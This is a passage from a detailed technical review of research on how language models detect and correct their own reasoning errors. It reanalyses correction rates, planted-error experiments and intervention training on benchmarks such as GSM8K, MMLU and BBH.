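| Setup or interpretation | 44% | 25% | 38% |
| Logic | 33% | 13% | 25% |
| Calculation | 22% | 62% | 37% |

### Hints from the model's own guess

Li writes in the abstract that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected eight errors with a hint and five without. That rise could easily be due to chance, but the falls for GPT-3.5 and Claude are unlikely to be. Li doesn't report which errors each model corrected both with and without a hint. Even if no model corrected the same error both times, a fall as large as GPT-3.5's would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, and one as large as Claude's about 0.2%.

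Nobody checked whether the hints pointed to the right step. Many probably pointed to the wrong one, since even GPT-4o missed nearly half of the first errors when Srivatsa and colleagues tested it on GSM8K. A wrong hint directs the model to a correct step instead of the error. The result is a reason not to trust a model's own guess about where the error is, but it doesn't conflict with Tyen and colleagues' finding that restarting from the error's true location helps.

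Claude detected only 15 errors but later corrected 43, so at least 28 of its corrections were to solutions it had judged right. It may have solved those problems again. GPT-3.5 detected 137 errors and corrected 45, but Li didn't test detection on right answers, so GPT-3.5 may just have tended to call any solution wrong.

Li also didn't count the answers that a second pass would change from right to wrong. DeepSeek had 470 right answers, and losing five of them, about 1%, would cancel its five corrections. GPT-3.5 would have to lose 45 of its 332 right answers, or 14%, to cancel its corrections.

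### Five corrections out of 30

DeepSeek's correction rate is very uncertain because it made only 30 errors. Li's 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 35%. The usual test for comparing two proportions divides the gap between DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 by its standard error:

z = (45/168 − 5/30) / 0.086 ≈ 1.2

If the two models had the same underlying correction rate, a gap at least this large would occur about 24% of the time (p ≈ 0.24). For DeepSeek and Claude, the figure is about 16%. With three more corrections, DeepSeek would have matched GPT-3.5's correction rate.

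A single run on 30 cases can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues repeated one of their tests of Qwen2.5-72B five times on the same 30 problems, with some randomness in the sampling. Depending on the run, the model rejected from three to six of the false claims (10% to 20%).

Some of DeepSeek's 30 errors may not have been errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave 300 GSM8K questions to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 badly written questions and corrected the answer to another. One removed question describes ten stalls of cows and then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls". On average, these faults accounted for 48% of the models' errors on the original questions. DeepSeek-V3 made only three errors on the remaining 274 questions.

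In that sample, faulty questions added about five errors per model, which would be about eight in a set of 500. That is more than a quarter of DeepSeek's errors but only 5% of GPT-3.5's. If neither model could correct these eight, DeepSeek corrected 5 of its 22 real errors (23%) and GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 160 (28%), which halves the gap between their correction rates. This estimate is rough because Li's longer problems may have more or fewer faults.

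The gap is much firmer for repeated attempts. GPT-3.5 corrected 67.9% of its errors over three rounds and DeepSeek 20.0%, which gives a z of about 4.9, far too large to be chance. If each round independently corrected an error with probability c, three rounds would correct a share of

1 − (1 − c)³

If c is each model's correction rate without a hint, this gives 61% for GPT-3.5, 64% for Claude and 42% for DeepSeek. GPT-3.5 and Claude came fairly close to these figures, but DeepSeek reached 20% in the first round and did not improve after that.

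Most of DeepSeek's errors therefore seem to have been persistent. Deep errors would persist, but so would right answers that a faulty answer key marks as wrong. Li also doesn't explain what ended the rounds. If they ended as soon as an answer matched the key, a model had three chances to reach the right answer and could not then switch to a wrong one.

### Models that label their own errors

Each model classified its own errors, and Li acknowledges as a limitation that nobody compared the labels with human ones. Claude had to classify its error in each of 148 solutions, although it had judged 133 of them correct. The appendix that Li cites for the labelling prompt contains the correction prompt instead.

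Models can also overuse the calculation label, as GPT-4 did in the tests by Li, Wang and colleagues. If GPT-3.5 did the same with its own errors, its 62% figure for calculation errors is too high, and the difference from DeepSeek may come partly from how the two models label errors.

DeepSeek's percentages can't come from all 30 of its errors. Thirteen out of 30 is 43% and 14 out of 30 is 47%, so no count out of 30 gives its 44%. Its three percentages fit a total of 9, 18 or 27 labelled errors. If the total was nine, DeepSeek's 22% for calculation is two errors, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 60%. The percentages for GPT-3.5 and Claude fit their full totals.

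Li had type labels for many of the errors and correction results for all of them, but doesn't report how often the models corrected each type. The claim that calculation errors are easier to correct therefore rests on comparisons between models rather than between error types. Studies that did measure correction by type have found conflicting results for calculation errors.

### Fitting the formula to the three models

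The formula R = Σ p(t) · r(t) can test whether the mix of error types explains the gap. Suppose that all three models correct calculation errors at the same rate, a, and all other errors at the same rate, b. The figures for DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 then give two equations:

0.22a + 0.78b = 0.167 (DeepSeek)

0.62a + 0.38b = 0.268 (GPT-3.5)

The solution is a ≈ 0.36 and b ≈ 0.11, so the models would correct about 36% of calculation errors and 11% of the rest. This looks like good support for the error depth hypothesis, but two equations with two unknowns nearly always have a solution. Claude provides the test:

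0.37 × 0.36 + 0.63 × 0.11 ≈ 0.20

Claude's predicted correction rate is 20%, or 30 corrections, but it made 43, or 29%. Its share of calculation errors lies between those of DeepSeek and GPT-3.5, so its predicted correction rate must lie between theirs, but Claude corrected a larger share of its errors than either model. Using separate rates for setup and logic errors doesn't explain the difference, because every combination of rates that fits the other two models still predicts 20% to 21% for Claude.

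This is only weak evidence against the idea that the mix of error types explains everything. The prediction depends on DeepSeek's five corrections, and a miss this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time even if the idea were right. If DeepSeek had corrected eight errors instead of five, a and b would both be about 0.27, so error type would have no effect, and the prediction for Claude would be 27%, close to the actual 29%.

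### Harder problems or deeper errors

A strong model gets the easy problems right, so its remaining errors are mostly on hard ones. This could produce the gap even if both models make the same kinds of error. Suppose GPT-3.5 also failed all 30 problems that DeepSeek failed and, like DeepSeek, corrected five of them. It would then have corrected 40 of its other 138 errors, or 29%. The two models would correct the shared problems at the same rate, and GPT-3.5's higher overall rate would come entirely from easier problems that DeepSeek solved. Li doesn't report which problems more than one model failed.

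Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, found signs of such an effect in GSM8K, using a different procedure in which one model chose between two answers written by another. This corrected roughly 13% to 16% of wrong answers to questions of up to five sentences, but only 4% of those to longer questions. The result is exploratory because Reitich picked sentence count after seeing that it showed the largest differences among six features.

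In a cleaner test with computer-generated arithmetic, one model reworked each problem after seeing another model's solution. Reitich used correction and spoiling rates from some problems to predict accuracy on others. When the new problems all had the same number of nested operations, predictions from a single overall pair of rates were off by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 3.8 points when each level of nesting had its own rates. A correction rate measured on one mix of problems may therefore not apply to another, even for the same model and prompt.

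The best evidence that stronger models' errors are different comes from a study of error detection, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, then had every model judge solutions by all 15. To compare errors on the same problems, they measured error detection only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts.

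Errors by stronger models were harder to detect. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on how often models rejected wrong solutions.

Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to look for surface errors, such as a solution that contradicts itself, and found fewer in stronger models' solutions. In their examples, a strong model misses a case early and then reasons consistently from there. This resembles Li's idea of a deep error, but Zhou and colleagues distinguish consistent solutions from inconsistent ones, not setup errors from calculation errors. A solution with a calculation error such as 3 × 6 = 16 is also consistent if the later additions are correct.

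Faulty answer keys may partly explain the result. Every model is likely to "fail" a question with a wrong key at least once, so the selection tends to keep such questions. A strong model's "wrong" answer to one of them may well be right, and a judge that accepts it then counts as having missed an error. It's unclear how many such questions there were. The experiment also didn't ask any model to correct the errors.

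### Results from other models

Nobody appears to have repeated Li's experiment. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites the paradox as a finding, along with the explanation that stronger models make deeper errors, but doesn't retest either.

The closest thing to a replication is an earlier study by Yang and colleagues, who tested 11 models on GSM8K in 2024. They measured separately how often each model kept its correct answers and how often it fixed its wrong ones. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the share of wrong answers it fixed was about 0.1. Llama 3 70B started at 90.7% accuracy and fixed 48.1% of its errors, while DeepSeek-67B started at 82.4% and fixed 3.7%.

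Eight of the 11 models form pairs from the same family. For each pair, the table shows the share of wrong answers that the weaker and the stronger model fixed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions.

| Weaker and stronger model | GSM8K | MMLU | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 44.9%, 48.1% | 13.1%, 16.2% | 29.8%, 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 72B | 14.5%, 7.5% | 18.0%, 13.5% | 13.8%, 41.5% |
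| DeepSeek 7B and 67B | 5.6%, 3.7% | 1.3%, 12.9% | 1.2%, 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo | 33.8%, 23.9% | 20.5%, 49.6% | 58.8%, 40.6% |

On GSM8K, the stronger model fixed a smaller share of its errors in three of the four pairs, as Li would expect. On each of the other two tests, it fixed a larger share in three of the four pairs. Many differences between model families are larger than those within them, which suggests that a model's readiness to change its answer matters a great deal. On a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer always corrects it.

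The correction rate also depends on how the prompt is worded. When Yang and colleagues simply asked Llama 3 8B the GSM8K questions again, it fixed 44.9% of its errors. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered this to 32.9%, and one that encouraged criticism raised it to 47.9%. The 15-point difference between these two prompts is larger than the 10-point gap between DeepSeek and GPT-3.5.

Newer models don't show a steady pattern either. Stav and colleagues report results from which correction rates can be calculated for five models on two very different tasks. The first is SAT, in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula and can easily check an answer. The other is the open-ended part of the reasoning benchmark BBEH.

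| Model | SAT, right at first | SAT, errors corrected | BBEH, right at first | BBEH, errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% | 50% | 17% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% | 58% | 38% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 74% | 29% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% | 68% | 35% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% | 100% | 81% | 9% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on both tasks. It made very few errors on SAT and corrected all of them. On BBEH, it corrected a smaller share of its errors than any other model. This low rate fits the error depth hypothesis, but the BBEH problems the model failed were probably also the hardest.

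Tie and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 gained little from additional self-correction. This seems to agree with Li, but it may only mean that a strong model has few errors left to correct.

### An experiment that could settle it

To have an 80% chance of confirming a difference as large as 17% versus 27%, researchers would need about 260 wrong answers from each model. At DeepSeek's error rate, that would take about 4,300 problems like Li's, and the GSM8K test set has only 1,319. The experiment would need harder problems, with answers that people have checked.

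Every model would then try to correct every model's errors on the same problems, much as Zhou and colleagues did for detection. All solutions would have to appear in the same kind of message, because models treat their own text differently from a user's. The results would differ depending on which of the competing explanations is correct.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Stronger models make deeper errors | On the same problems, every model corrects fewer of the strong model's errors than of the weak model's |
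| Stronger models fail on harder problems | The gap disappears when the problems are the same |
| The strong model is poor at revising | It corrects fewer errors than other models do, whoever made them |
| The answer key is faulty | The gap shrinks once people have checked the answers |

The models should also solve each problem again without seeing the old solution, to show how many corrections come from having another try. Including answers that were right the first time would show how many a second pass makes wrong.

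To test the role of error type, people who don't know which model wrote a solution would label its first unretracted error. The gap in correction rates between models A and B then splits exactly into two parts:

R_A − R_B = Σ (p_A − p_B) · (r_A + r_B)/2 + Σ (r_A − r_B) · (p_A + p_B)/2

Both sums run over the error types. The first is the part of the gap due to making different kinds of error, and the second is the part due to correcting the same kinds at different rates. If Li is right, the first sum should account for most of the gap, even on problems of equal difficulty.

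Li could make a small start with the existing data by comparing DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 only on problems that both failed. There are at most 30 of these, too few to settle the question, but neither model would have an easier set of problems.

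## Planted-error experiments: early errors, late errors and hard problems

In Li's data, error type and problem difficulty vary together. Researchers can separate such influences by planting errors at chosen steps. Three such experiments seem to disagree about where an error does the most harm. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* reports that a wrong first step matters most. *ASCoT* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found late errors more harmful than early ones. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) found early errors more harmful, but task difficulty mattered much more than the error's position.

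| Experiment | Problems | Planted text | Position | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* | AIME competition problems | A nearly finished solution with an altered result | Start of the model's thinking | Accuracy of 28.5% instead of 94.8% in one model, and 37.0% instead of 71.4% in another |
| Zhang and colleagues | GSM8K | One altered number | Step 2, 3 or 4 of four | Accuracy fell by 14.64, 29.56 and 51.69 points |
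| Jia and Mu | GSM8K, MMLU and BBH (a set of harder reasoning tasks) | One altered number or operator, or a false claim | 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through | 33.5%, 27.4% and 22.5% of errors led to a wrong answer |

### A "first step" that holds a whole solution

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. The paper's "first step" is everything a model writes before the first "Alternatively", a word that often introduces a new approach. This step can be thousands of tokens long and contain many steps of the kind that ProcessBench's annotators labelled.

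To plant an error, the researchers took the final write-up of a problem the model had solved, removed the sentences that only repeated the answer, and changed the remaining result by 1 or 10. They then put this text at the start of the model's thinking, followed by "Alternatively", and let the model continue. In their example, the solution correctly finds a length of 100/13, but the planted text gives the sum of the numerator and denominator as 103 instead of 113. In the ticket problem, the planted text would list $24 for the adults, $18 for the children and a total of $52.

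The error therefore comes at the end of a solution but at the beginning of the model's thinking. Redoing one addition would fix it, yet DeepSeek reached the right answer only 28.5% of the time and Qwen3-8B only 37.0%.

The higher figures, 94.8% and 71.4%, come from the same text with the correct result, which practically gives the model the answer. The drop therefore shows how much a wrong result hurts compared with a right one, not compared with no planted text. After the wrong result, DeepSeek went on to write about 1,100 tokens and Qwen3-8B about 8,100. Qwen3-8B wrote almost as much when the planted result was right, and still ended with a wrong answer in more than a quarter of those cases.

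The paper's often-quoted 40% drop comes from first steps that the models wrote themselves. The researchers stopped a model after its first step, asked for an answer, and counted the step as incorrect if the answer was wrong. Final accuracy after such steps was 40% lower on average. But a first step that contains no false statement can still lead to a wrong answer because it is unfinished, and unfinished first steps are more likely on harder problems. Within three bands of difficulty, the drop was still 33% to 43%, although each band covered a wide range.

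The same paper includes a test called LaBoR, which gives a smaller effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote first steps for competition problems, and the researchers kept only those from which neither this model nor its 14-billion-parameter relative reached the right answer. Eight models then attempted 53 problems with and without one of these first steps. Adding the step lowered most models' accuracy by 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points, or about two to six problems, but did not lower Qwen3-235B-A22B's. Even this model solved only 47.2% of the problems, so the models had few right answers to lose.

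Some of these first steps may not contain an error. In one published example, the model has to count the colourings of a 2 × 2 grid, and the annotation lists two mistakes. One is the claim that each small square has two shared and two unshared sides, but that claim is true. The other is an unnecessary abstraction, which may be a poor choice but isn't a false statement.

### An error with nothing after it

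Zhang and colleagues took correct GSM8K chains by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, either changed a number slightly or replaced an operator with its inverse, such as + with −, and had the model continue from there. In four-step chains, changing a number lowered accuracy by 14.64 points at step 2, 29.56 at step 3 and 51.69 at step 4. The drop roughly halved with each additional step after the error.

The number of steps remaining after an error seems to matter more than how many steps come before it. Swapping an operator in step 2 lowered the score by 43.97 points in two-step chains, where step 2 is the last, but by only 17.91 points in three-step chains.

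One of their illustrations shows why. A baker makes 120 cookies, sells a quarter of them and bakes 30 more. If the first step gives 120 ÷ 4 as 25, the model rechecks the division in the next step and still reaches 120. If the last step gives 90 + 30 as 115, the answer is 115. The model has almost no room to recover from an error in the last step, although it can still redo the sum when it states its answer.

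Zhang and colleagues suggest a different explanation, "semantic commitment", in which a model becomes more attached to its line of reasoning as the chain grows, and so less able to question it. A test of this would fix the number of steps after the error and vary the number before it. An older set of figures in the paper allows that comparison for last-step errors. A changed number lowered the score by 59.92 points in two-step chains, 60.47 in three-step chains and 61.70 in four-step chains, which hardly suggests growing commitment. A swapped operator lowered it by 69.67, 75.77 and 80.80 points, which fits the idea better, but longer chains also tend to belong to harder problems. For a changed number at the end of a four-step chain, the drop is 61.70 points in the older figures and 51.69 in the newer ones, so small differences in either set mean little.

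The correction system that the paper builds on these results checks late steps more readily. It multiplies a step's estimated chance of being faulty by a weight for its position,

I(k) = w · e^(α(k − 1))

where k is the number of the step and w and α are constants fitted to the planted-error results. With Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the system scored 86.9% with this weight and 84.3% when every step had the same weight. But k counts from the start of the chain, so step 2 has the same weight in a two-step chain as in an eight-step one, even though the paper's own results show very different losses.

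### When early errors do more harm

Jia and Mu worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model, and kept only the 7,691 problems that it had solved in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They sorted the resulting 21,238 continuations by what the model did next.

Suppose a girl in a problem has 5 apples and buys 3 more, but the altered step has her buying 7, for a total of 12. In a bypass, the model answers 8 without mentioning the error. In self-correction, it explicitly corrects the 7 to 3 and then answers 8. In propagation, it answers 12.

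| Position of the error | Bypass | Self-correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way through | 37.2% | 29.3% | 33.5% |
| 50% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.4% |
| 75% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 22.5% |

Different definitions of early and late errors explain part of the conflict with the other experiments. An error three quarters of the way through a chain usually has steps after it, so the table mostly leaves out the last-step errors that did the most damage in *ASCoT*. The planted text in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* counts as an early error because it comes early in the model's thinking, but the mistake itself resembles a last-step error.

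In Jia and Mu's data, the planted error propagated more often when more steps were left (41.0% with nine or more, against 19.7% with one or two), whereas in *ASCoT* having more steps left helped the model. The kind of task may explain the difference. Only 2,189 of Jia and Mu's 21,238 continuations come from GSM8K. On MMLU and BBH, the planted step often states or supports a wrong answer, for example by declaring that the answer is clearly B. Such a claim has little to contradict it early in the chain, but late in the chain it follows a long stretch of correct reasoning that favours another option. In a word problem, by contrast, the answer doesn't appear until the last calculation.

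The definitions also don't explain why the effects differ in size. On GSM8K, Gemma propagated only 3.9% of the planted errors, while even the mildest change in the four-step chains lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by nearly 15 points. The models and the exact alterations differ, and either could be the reason.

A larger experiment with reasoning models also found that earlier interruptions did more damage. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct reasoning chains from nine open models and interrupted each model's own chains at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They used seven kinds of interruption, including a wrong step, an invented fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia, and sampled eight continuations each time. In most cases the models recovered almost perfectly, and larger models did better.

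At the 90% mark of a long chain, the model has probably already worked out the right answer and may be checking it. A late error then contradicts a result already in the chain. The harm from an error therefore seems to depend on how much correct work comes before it and how much checking can come after it, and its position as a percentage doesn't directly measure either.

### Hard problems and types of error

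Gemma's propagation rate was much higher on harder tasks: 3.9% on GSM8K (where its normal accuracy was 86.5%), 22.3% on MMLU (74.8%) and 40.9% on BBH (57.9%). Error type might have caused some of this gap, because Jia and Mu had planted only numerical errors in GSM8K. To check, they also planted false claims in GSM8K chains, and these propagated only 6.5% of the time. Numerical errors in BBH's multi-step arithmetic propagated 64.5% of the time.

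The size of a numerical change made little difference. Adding 1 to a number misled Gemma about as often as doubling it and adding 3, on both the easy and the hard arithmetic.

A logistic regression on 28,584 continuations compares the influence of difficulty and error type. Its measure of fit is deviance, which is higher when the predictions are worse. Adding the type of error lowered the deviance by 29.4, adding difficulty lowered it by a further 3,567.0, and allowing the two to interact lowered it by 13.8. Difficulty therefore accounts for

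3,567.0 / (29.4 + 3,567.0 + 13.8) ≈ 98.8%

of the explained deviance, and type for 0.8%. If difficulty goes in first, the shares are 96.7% and 2.9%.

These are shares of the variation the regression explains, not of the total variation. Roughly a quarter of the continuations propagated the error, which implies a total deviance of about 32,000. Difficulty and type together explain around 11% of that deviance, leaving most of the variation in whether Gemma recovers from an error unexplained.

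Another limitation of the regression is that it separates errors only into numerical changes and false claims, so it can't show whether a misreading is harder to recover from than a wrong setup. Among the false claims, propagation on MMLU ranged from 8.5% when the planted step contradicted a premise to 31.0% when it was a confident assertion of a wrong answer. On BBH the range was narrower, from 32.4% to 43.8%.

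In multi-step arithmetic, numerical errors propagated 64.5% of the time and false claims 18.6%. The regression can't attribute this gap to error type, because its hardest difficulty level contains only the numerical errors. When Jia and Mu merged that level with the rest of BBH, difficulty still accounted for 97.1% of the explained deviance, so the main result doesn't depend on keeping that level separate. But the result doesn't show that error type is unimportant.

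The best evidence that planted errors propagate more on harder problems comes from within MMLU, where every question has four options and the planted errors are of the same five kinds. Propagation was 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma got 93% of the questions right, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it got 36% right.

Even here, guessing may contribute. Suppose that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random. If it knows a share k of the answers, its accuracy is

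k + (1 − k)/4

An accuracy of 36% then means that k is about 15% and about 59% of the right answers were lucky guesses, compared with about 3% at 93% accuracy. A lucky guess is easy to overturn because the model has no sound solution to return to. All seven of Jia and Mu's alterations introduce an error, so their experiment doesn't measure how often a harmless change of wording would have overturned the same answers.

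Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern, propagating 12.4% of errors on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BBH. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, propagated far fewer, between 2.7% and 16.8%. But the researchers altered its written solution, which comes after its thinking. If the thinking remained in the context, the model could have taken the right answer from there.

Reasoning models also seem better at locating errors. In von Recum and colleagues' tests on BIG-Bench Mistake, OpenAI's o3 identified the right step 84% of the time on average across the five tasks, compared with 40% for GPT-4.

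### Did the model correct the error or ignore it?

Jia and Mu used Claude Haiku, an Anthropic model, to classify the less obvious continuations. By its labels, Gemma bypassed the error in 45.3% of all cases, corrected it in 26.9% and propagated it in 27.8%. The split between bypass and self-correction depended on the wording of Haiku's prompt. When Jia and Mu ran the 15,336 continuations without propagation through four different prompts, the share labelled bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

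In one example of this difficulty, the planted step gives not(True) as True. The model never mentions the error but uses the correct value, False, in its next calculation. The main prompt told Haiku to count silent use of the right value as self-correction. The strictest definition of self-correction would exclude this case, because it requires the model to show that it noticed the error.

Two people then labelled 500 continuations without seeing Haiku's labels. They agreed on 97.4% of them (Cohen's kappa = 0.93), and they agreed every time on whether an error had propagated (kappa = 1.00). Propagation is easier to judge because it requires a wrong final answer. The paper's labels matched the human consensus 96.2% of the time on propagation but only 76.0% on all three categories. The paper labelled 119 continuations as self-correction, and the annotators labelled 86 of those as bypass.

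The prompt with the strictest definition of self-correction agreed best with the annotators. Under that definition, only about 8% of all continuations count as self-correction, instead of 26.9%. When Gemma recovered, it usually did so without mentioning the error.

The annotators also found that 14 of 35 BBH cases the paper had labelled as propagation were mislabelled. The model's answer was right, but the scoring program had misread it, often by picking up a stray letter "A". In a random sample of 60 continuations, the annotators found propagation in none of 8 from GSM8K, 4 of 27 from MMLU and 6 of 25 from BBH. The three benchmarks rank in the same order as before, but the gap between MMLU and BBH is smaller and could be chance in so small a sample. The comparison between MMLU subjects doesn't have this problem.

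Silent recovery is also common in reasoning models. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the opening of a solution that ended with an arithmetic error, then put this text at the start of four models' thinking. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text says that 3 + 4 = 6. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters used this sum in its thinking and reached a total of $20. In its final answer, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct total, $18, without mentioning the change.

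On GSM8K, the three DeepSeek-R1 models reached the right answer despite wrong thinking in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected the error within their thinking in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its thinking in 42.7% of cases and recovered silently in another 20.1%.

Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction, but by Jia and Mu's definitions it is bypass. The model may have detected the error, or it may have solved the problem again when it wrote the answer. To find out which, Phan and colleagues changed the conditions. The table shows how often each model gave a right answer after wrong thinking.

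| Condition | Qwen3-4B | R1 8B | R1 14B | R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 20.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| "Wait" added after the error | 3.0% | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.3% |
| Thinking ends right after the error | 80.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
| Question hidden | 12.1% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Answer has to start by referring to the thinking | 12.2% | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |

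The fall after "Wait" is not a failure, because the models then fixed more of the errors in their thinking. Phan and colleagues argue that the results with the question hidden rule out the models ignoring their thinking and starting again. But the thinking repeats the important numbers from the question, such as the 16 eggs and the $2 price, so a model can solve the problem again from those. The high rates when the thinking ends right after the error also fit this explanation.

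Memory of the published answers is a less likely explanation, because the models recovered as readily, or nearly so, on new versions of the problems with different names and numbers.

### How planted errors differ from natural ones

The models rarely recovered like this from their own mistakes. On unaltered GSM8K, Phan and colleagues found wrong thinking followed by a right answer in at most 1.9% of all problems, most of which the models solved without trouble. When the thinking was wrong, a right answer followed 5% to 11% of the time, depending on the model. This is still far below the 55% to 78% for the DeepSeek-R1 models after planted errors, and close to the recovery rates that Tsui measured on small models' real errors.

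The main reason is probably that researchers usually plant errors in problems that the model can solve. Jia and Mu kept only problems that Gemma had answered correctly, and von Recum and colleagues kept only those that all nine of their models had solved. If the planted error is a wrong sum for 3 + 4, such a model only has to redo the addition. When a model makes its own error, it may lack the knowledge to do better, and a second attempt then fails too. Recovery rates after planted errors therefore overstate how often models would recover from natural ones. These experiments also can't test whether stronger models make deeper errors, since the researchers choose the errors.

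Planted errors can also read differently from a model's own. Jia and Mu acknowledge that no model would spontaneously write some of their false claims. They compare these claims to wrong information that reaches a model from outside, such as a faulty tool output or an edited passage.

Von Recum and colleagues found that accuracy fell even when another model paraphrased the chains without changing their meaning. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". Some of the loss of accuracy from a planted step may therefore come from its wording rather than its error.

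The planted errors in that study are also not always errors. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The paper's example of a wrong step is that the new number equals 500 plus the original, and is 12 less than nine times the original. Both statements are true. If many of the "wrong" steps were like this one, the models' recovery from them would be less impressive.

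Findings from planted errors may also carry over only weakly to ordinary problem-solving. Phan and colleagues compared the models' internal activations when they recovered from a planted error with those when there had been no error. They added the average difference to the activations while the models were working. After planted errors on GSM8K, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting the difference lowered accuracy to just over 50%. On 500 unaltered MATH problems, adding it changed the four models' accuracy by no more than 1.4 points, but the models already solved about 90% or more, which left little room for improvement. On the harder AIME problems from 2024, two of the models each solved one more problem out of 30 and the other two did not improve.

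## Intervention Training: replacing the first wrong step

Planted errors show how a model handles a mistake on a problem it can usually solve. *InT* (short for intervention training), released in January 2026, instead covers a model's own mistakes on problems it almost never solves. An intervention is one new step that replaces the first wrong one.

### How the method works

The main model is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model. The procedure has five stages:

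1. The model attempts a problem and fails. The researchers divide its chain into steps at blank lines.
2. The same model receives the problem, a reference solution and its own chain, which the prompt describes as a student's work.
3. It compares the chain with the reference solution step by step and names the first critical error, skipping any mistake that a later step corrects.
4. It writes one replacement step in the student's voice. This should sketch the way forward without stating the answer.
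5. The researchers delete the wrong step and everything after it, insert the replacement, and let the model continue without the reference solution.

One problem is to find the smallest possible number of different blocks of 2025 consecutive terms in an infinite sequence of integers that never settles into a repeating pattern. Step 14 of the model's solution is the claim that a sequence with finitely many such blocks must eventually repeat. More than 100 steps later, the model answers "infinity". The replacement step is to try a sequence of 0s and 1s instead, such as the Fibonacci word, which has exactly k + 1 different blocks of length k.

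The right answer is 2026, which is k + 1 when k is 2025. The replacement passed the check for leaked answers because it doesn't contain the number 2026. The prompt also tells the model to revise any replacement that lacks a key insight needed for the solution. A replacement step can therefore supply much more than a correction.

### Deleting the error or supplying the right step

The researchers tested the replacements on 334 olympiad-level problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts at each. They had the model continue from several starting points.

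| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Share of attempts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.0984% |
| The chain up to and including the wrong step | 29 | 0.0713% |
| The chain up to just before the wrong step | 31 | 0.0726% |
| The same, plus a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.171% |
| The same, plus a replacement written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |

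Deleting the wrong step barely helped. The model could sometimes finish the problem once it had the right step, but it hardly ever came up with that step itself. A rough calculation shows how rarely. Suppose that every new step is either as bad as the deleted one or as good as the replacement, and that a share w of them are good. Then

0.0726 = 1.56w + 0.0713(1 − w)

and w is about 0.0009, or one step in 1,100. There were so few right answers that this estimate is very uncertain, but w is unlikely to be above 3%.

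Starting over solved nine more problems than continuing from the correct part of the chain. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that keeping the correct part helped on these problems.

The percentages don't fit the 32 attempts per problem that *InT* reports. To solve 29 of 334 problems at least once, the model needs at least 29 right answers in 10,688 attempts, which is 0.27%. The lowest percentages would fit 128 attempts per problem. The mismatch doesn't change the order of the results.

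Deleting the step may also have failed to help because the model picked the wrong step. It located its own errors, and the researchers don't report how often it was right. If a step before the one it picked was already wrong, that error stayed in the chain and every new attempt built on it.

An earlier version of the experiment gives some support to this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, located the errors in chains by e3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Of 235 problems that e3-1.7B had failed 32 times, it solved 98 when it started afresh, 120 when it continued from just before the error, and 145 when it was also given Gemini's replacement step. Here the location helped almost as much as the new step, as the backtracking results on BIG-Bench Mistake would suggest. But these problems may also have been easier for the model, since 32 failures are weaker evidence of difficulty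 than 128.

Replacing the first wrong step with a correct one was usually not enough. Qwen3-4B-Instruct still failed 254 of the 334 problems, and on the 80 it solved, only about 6.5% of its attempts succeeded. When a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, wrote the replacement steps, the number solved rose to 101. Most of the 334 problems must have contained further difficulties after the first error.

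### Training on the replacement steps

Standard reinforcement learning rewards each attempt at a problem based on its final answer. When some attempts succeed and others fail, it makes every step of the failed attempts less likely, including the correct steps. When every attempt fails, the model learns nothing. This happened in more than 80% of the groups of attempts on the hard training problems.

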